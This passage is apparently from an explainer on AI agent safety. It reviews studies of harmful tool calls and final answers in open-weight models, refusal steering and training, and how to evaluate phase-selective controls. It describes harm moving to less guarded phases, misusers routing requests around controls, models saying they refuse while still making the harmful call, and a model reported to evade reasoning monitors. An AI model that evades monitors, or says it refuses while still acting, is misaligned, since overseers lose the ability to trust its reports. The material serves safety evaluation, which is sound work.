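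P(harm) = (23/296 × 23/23) + (273/296 × 176/273) = 199/296 = 67.2%

In the table, the middle three columns are shares of all harmful requests. The last column, calculated from the same results, covers only the requests on which the model made no call:

| Model | Called the tool | Harmful response after a call | Harmful response without a call | All harmful responses | Harmful share of no-call responses |
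|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 42.2% | 0.0% | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 30.4% | 12.2% | 42.6% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 54.4% | 1.4% | 55.7% | 4.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 64.5% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 64.9% | 4.7% | 69.6% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 78.0% | 0.7% | 78.7% | 6.7% |

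The last column is a rough forecast of harm if a control blocked every call. If the blocked requests turned out like those that already involve no call, harm would fall from 69.6% to 30.4% in Hermes-3 but only from 67.2% to 64.5% in Mistral-7B. The count of harmful calls would fall to zero in both. Harm would not change in the two Llama models.

This forecast could be too optimistic. A model probably calls the tool on the requests it is most willing to carry out, so blocking those calls might produce more harmful answers than the table suggests. The forecast could also be too pessimistic, since a model that can't open the page may not know enough to help. Nawal and colleagues did not block any calls, so their results show where harm occurs but not how much of it would shift to final answers if calls were blocked. The risk also varies greatly between models. Responses without a call add an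 average of 11.2 percentage points to the rate of harm, but only 3.2 points if Mistral-7B is excluded.

Adding both a safety warning to the system prompt and a restriction to the tool's description lowered the average tool-call rate on harmful requests from 57% to 43% in six models, although Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose slightly. Only call rates were reported for this test, so some of the harm may have moved into the answers.

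### What makes a model hold back

The models called the tool on 95% to 100% of the summary requests, so something in the harmful requests was discouraging them. To find out what, Nawal and colleagues took 147 requests with three separable parts: a harmful topic, an operation and a detail. In one of their examples, the topic is a controlled substance, the operation is to explain how to produce it, and the detail is "step by step". They wrote eight versions of each request by keeping the topic and operation or replacing them with neutral phrases, and by keeping or removing the detail. The table shows the average call rate of the seven models:

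| Rest of the request | Neutral operation | Original operation |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral topic, no detail | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Original topic, no detail | 84.8% | 66.3% |
| Neutral topic, with detail | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| Original topic, with detail | 81.6% | 48.8% |

The effect of the operation is the average difference between the two columns, which is 19 points. The same calculation gives 8 points for the topic and 7 for the detail. The topic mattered mainly when the operation was harmful. It lowered the call rate by 8 to 22 points in those cases, and by less than 2 points when the operation was neutral.

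GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded most to the operation, by 23 to 51 points. Mistral-7B was the exception among the open-weight models, since the harmful operation made it call the tool slightly more often. The neutral phrases also changed the wording of the requests and sometimes made them less natural, so the 19 points may not be due to harmfulness alone.

### Written refusals and calls

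Of the tool calls that the seven models made on harmful requests, 33.6% came with a written refusal in the same turn, the mismatch that Cartagena and Teixeira had found in other models. The share ranged from 0% in Mistral-7B, which made few calls, to 46.6% in Mistral-Nemo. A control that checked only whether the answer contained a refusal would pass all these cases.

Nawal and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of refusal have a common cause inside the model. They measured a direction for written refusal with the tool removed, then steered along it at the point where the model decides whether to make a call. Compared with steering along a random direction, this lowered the call rate by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo, 33 points in Hermes-3 and 6 points in Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B. The test was uninformative in the other three models, because the call rate was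 already near zero or the random direction already had the largest effect the test could register. The researchers chose the steering strength separately for each model and do not report how the same steering affected summary requests. The steering could therefore have reduced Mistral-Nemo's tool use in general.

They also trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool. If written refusals and tool calls were entirely separate, this training should have had no effect on calls:

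| Model | Calls on harmful requests | Calls on summary requests after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% → 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% → 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 100.0% |

In the first three models, learning to refuse in writing made harmful calls much rarer and left harmless tool use almost intact. These are also the models in which steering lowered the call rate. Both drops were largest in Mistral-Nemo and smallest in Llama-3.1-8B. A change aimed at one phase can therefore improve another, as well as shift harm into it.

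The approach is unreliable and failed on the other four models. Llama-3.2-3B made about a fifth fewer harmless calls, Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool, and Qwen2.5-7B kept repeating the tokens for a tool call. Each model had only one training run, with the same settings for all of them, so different settings might have worked better. The three successful models still made a call on 28% to 51% of harmful requests.

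### The least guarded phase

Displacement matters more when someone is looking for a way around the control. Suppose a control blocks 90% of harmful attempts that use a tool call and 10% of those that use only the answer. If 80% of the attempts in a test use a tool call, the control will block

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

of them. A person who learns to ask for everything in the answer faces only the 10%. Against deliberate misuse, the least guarded phase sets the level of protection, and a developer gains more by improving that phase than by raising the 90% to 95%. The average is still the right figure for honest mistakes, such as an agent that confuses two clients, because nobody is choosing the route.

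Blocking forbidden calls may also fail to reduce how often an agent attempts them. Cartagena and Teixeira tested runtime contracts, which are rules that apply while the agent runs. The contracts reduced information leaks in all six models they tested but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. An agent that keeps trying, perhaps because the plan is still in its reasoning, has more chances to find a route the rules do not cover.

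A phase-selective control may also act on the wrong phase, either because the software misplaces a boundary or because a probe identifies phases by style, as the role probes of Ye and colleagues did. A developer can leave the control on whenever the harness's record of the phase is unclear, so that a mistake causes an unnecessary intervention rather than a missed one.

Monitors that read the reasoning can find only what the model writes there. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists among its main findings that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. A check on the recipient's address can catch an email to the wrong person even when the reasoning looks harmless. It can't catch bank details in the final answer, which needs its own check.

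### What a fair evaluation has to measure

The web-page tool in the study by Nawal and colleagues could only read, so any harm was in the final response. An email tool can do harm by itself. For an agent with such tools, the total is

P(harm) = P(harmful call) + P(harmful answer but no harmful call)

which counts each task once, even if both its call and its answer are harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control on tool calls lowers the first term from 40% to 10% while the second rises from 5% to 25%. Harmful calls have fallen by 30 points, but total harm has fallen only from 45% to 35%. A simple ratio describes the difference:

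uncovered share = rise in the second term / fall in the first term = 20/30 = 67%

Some of this harm may have existed before the control was added. If a task used to produce both a harmful call and a harmful answer, and now produces only the harmful answer, it moves from the first term to the second even though its answer has not changed. Researchers can separate this from true displacement by running the same task with the control on and off and checking whether the answer is harmful only when the control is on.

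They also need to test the controls in every combination, because harm that moves between phases can make each control look weak by itself. In another invented example, the rate of harm might be:

| Controls switched on | Rate of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Tool calls only | 35% |
| Final answers only | 38% |
| Both | 10% |

A developer who tested each control alone would see gains of 5 and 2 points and might discard both, although together they prevent three quarters of the harm. But if a control on the reasoning and a control on the tool call stop the same emails, each would look effective alone, and adding the second to the first would make little difference.

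Harmless tasks need as much attention as harmful ones. After refusal training, Granite and Mistral-7B made no harmful calls, but they also did worse on harmless tasks such as fetching a page for a summary. The same problem affects comparisons between models without special training. Command R looked safest in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, but it called a tool on only 40% of harmless requests.

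The harmless tasks should also resemble the harmful ones. Nawal and colleagues trained probes to flag harmful calls. For the harmless examples, they used requests in which neutral phrases replaced both the topic and the operation. The probes then wrongly flagged 91% to 100% of harmless requests about the same sensitive topics, such as requests with an educational or protective purpose. Once the training data included such requests, the probes caught over 98% of harmful calls with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but so did a classifier that read only the text of the request. For the accounting firm, a good test would include legitimate emails that contain bank details and would compare any probe with a text filter.

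A model can score well on a count of harmless calls and still be broken. After training, Qwen2.5-7B called the tool on every summary request, but it was only repeating the tokens for a call. An evaluation therefore has to check whether the agent finished the task and whether its answer is accurate and readable. Gupta and colleagues screened the outputs of their steering experiments for repetitive or meaningless text and did not interpret the results for any setting in which at least 25% of outputs failed this screen.

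How researchers define and score harm can matter as much as the control. Across the seven models in the web-page study, an average of 74.5% of responses after a call were harmful at the original threshold, but only 59.5% were at a stricter one. GPT-4o agreed with a human reviewer on 86% of a sample of 400 outputs. The fixed rules that Gupta and colleagues used to identify unsafe calls also wrongly flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless runs, so a control that changes the measured rate of unsafe calls by only one or two percentage points may have had no real effect.

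The test requests should also be different from those used to develop the control. When Nawal and colleagues removed the direction for the requested operation from Granite's activations, the call rate rose more than when they removed a random direction. The difference was 46 points on the requests they had used to choose the direction and layer, and 8 points on requests they had set aside.

Comparing uniform and phase-selective control also requires that both interfere equally with harmless work. If one control prevents 80% of harm and blocks 30% of legitimate emails, while the other prevents 60% and blocks 5%, the difference may come from how strongly each was applied rather than which phases it covered. Researchers could adjust each control until the agent completes the same share of harmless tasks to the same standard under both, then compare the total harm that remains.
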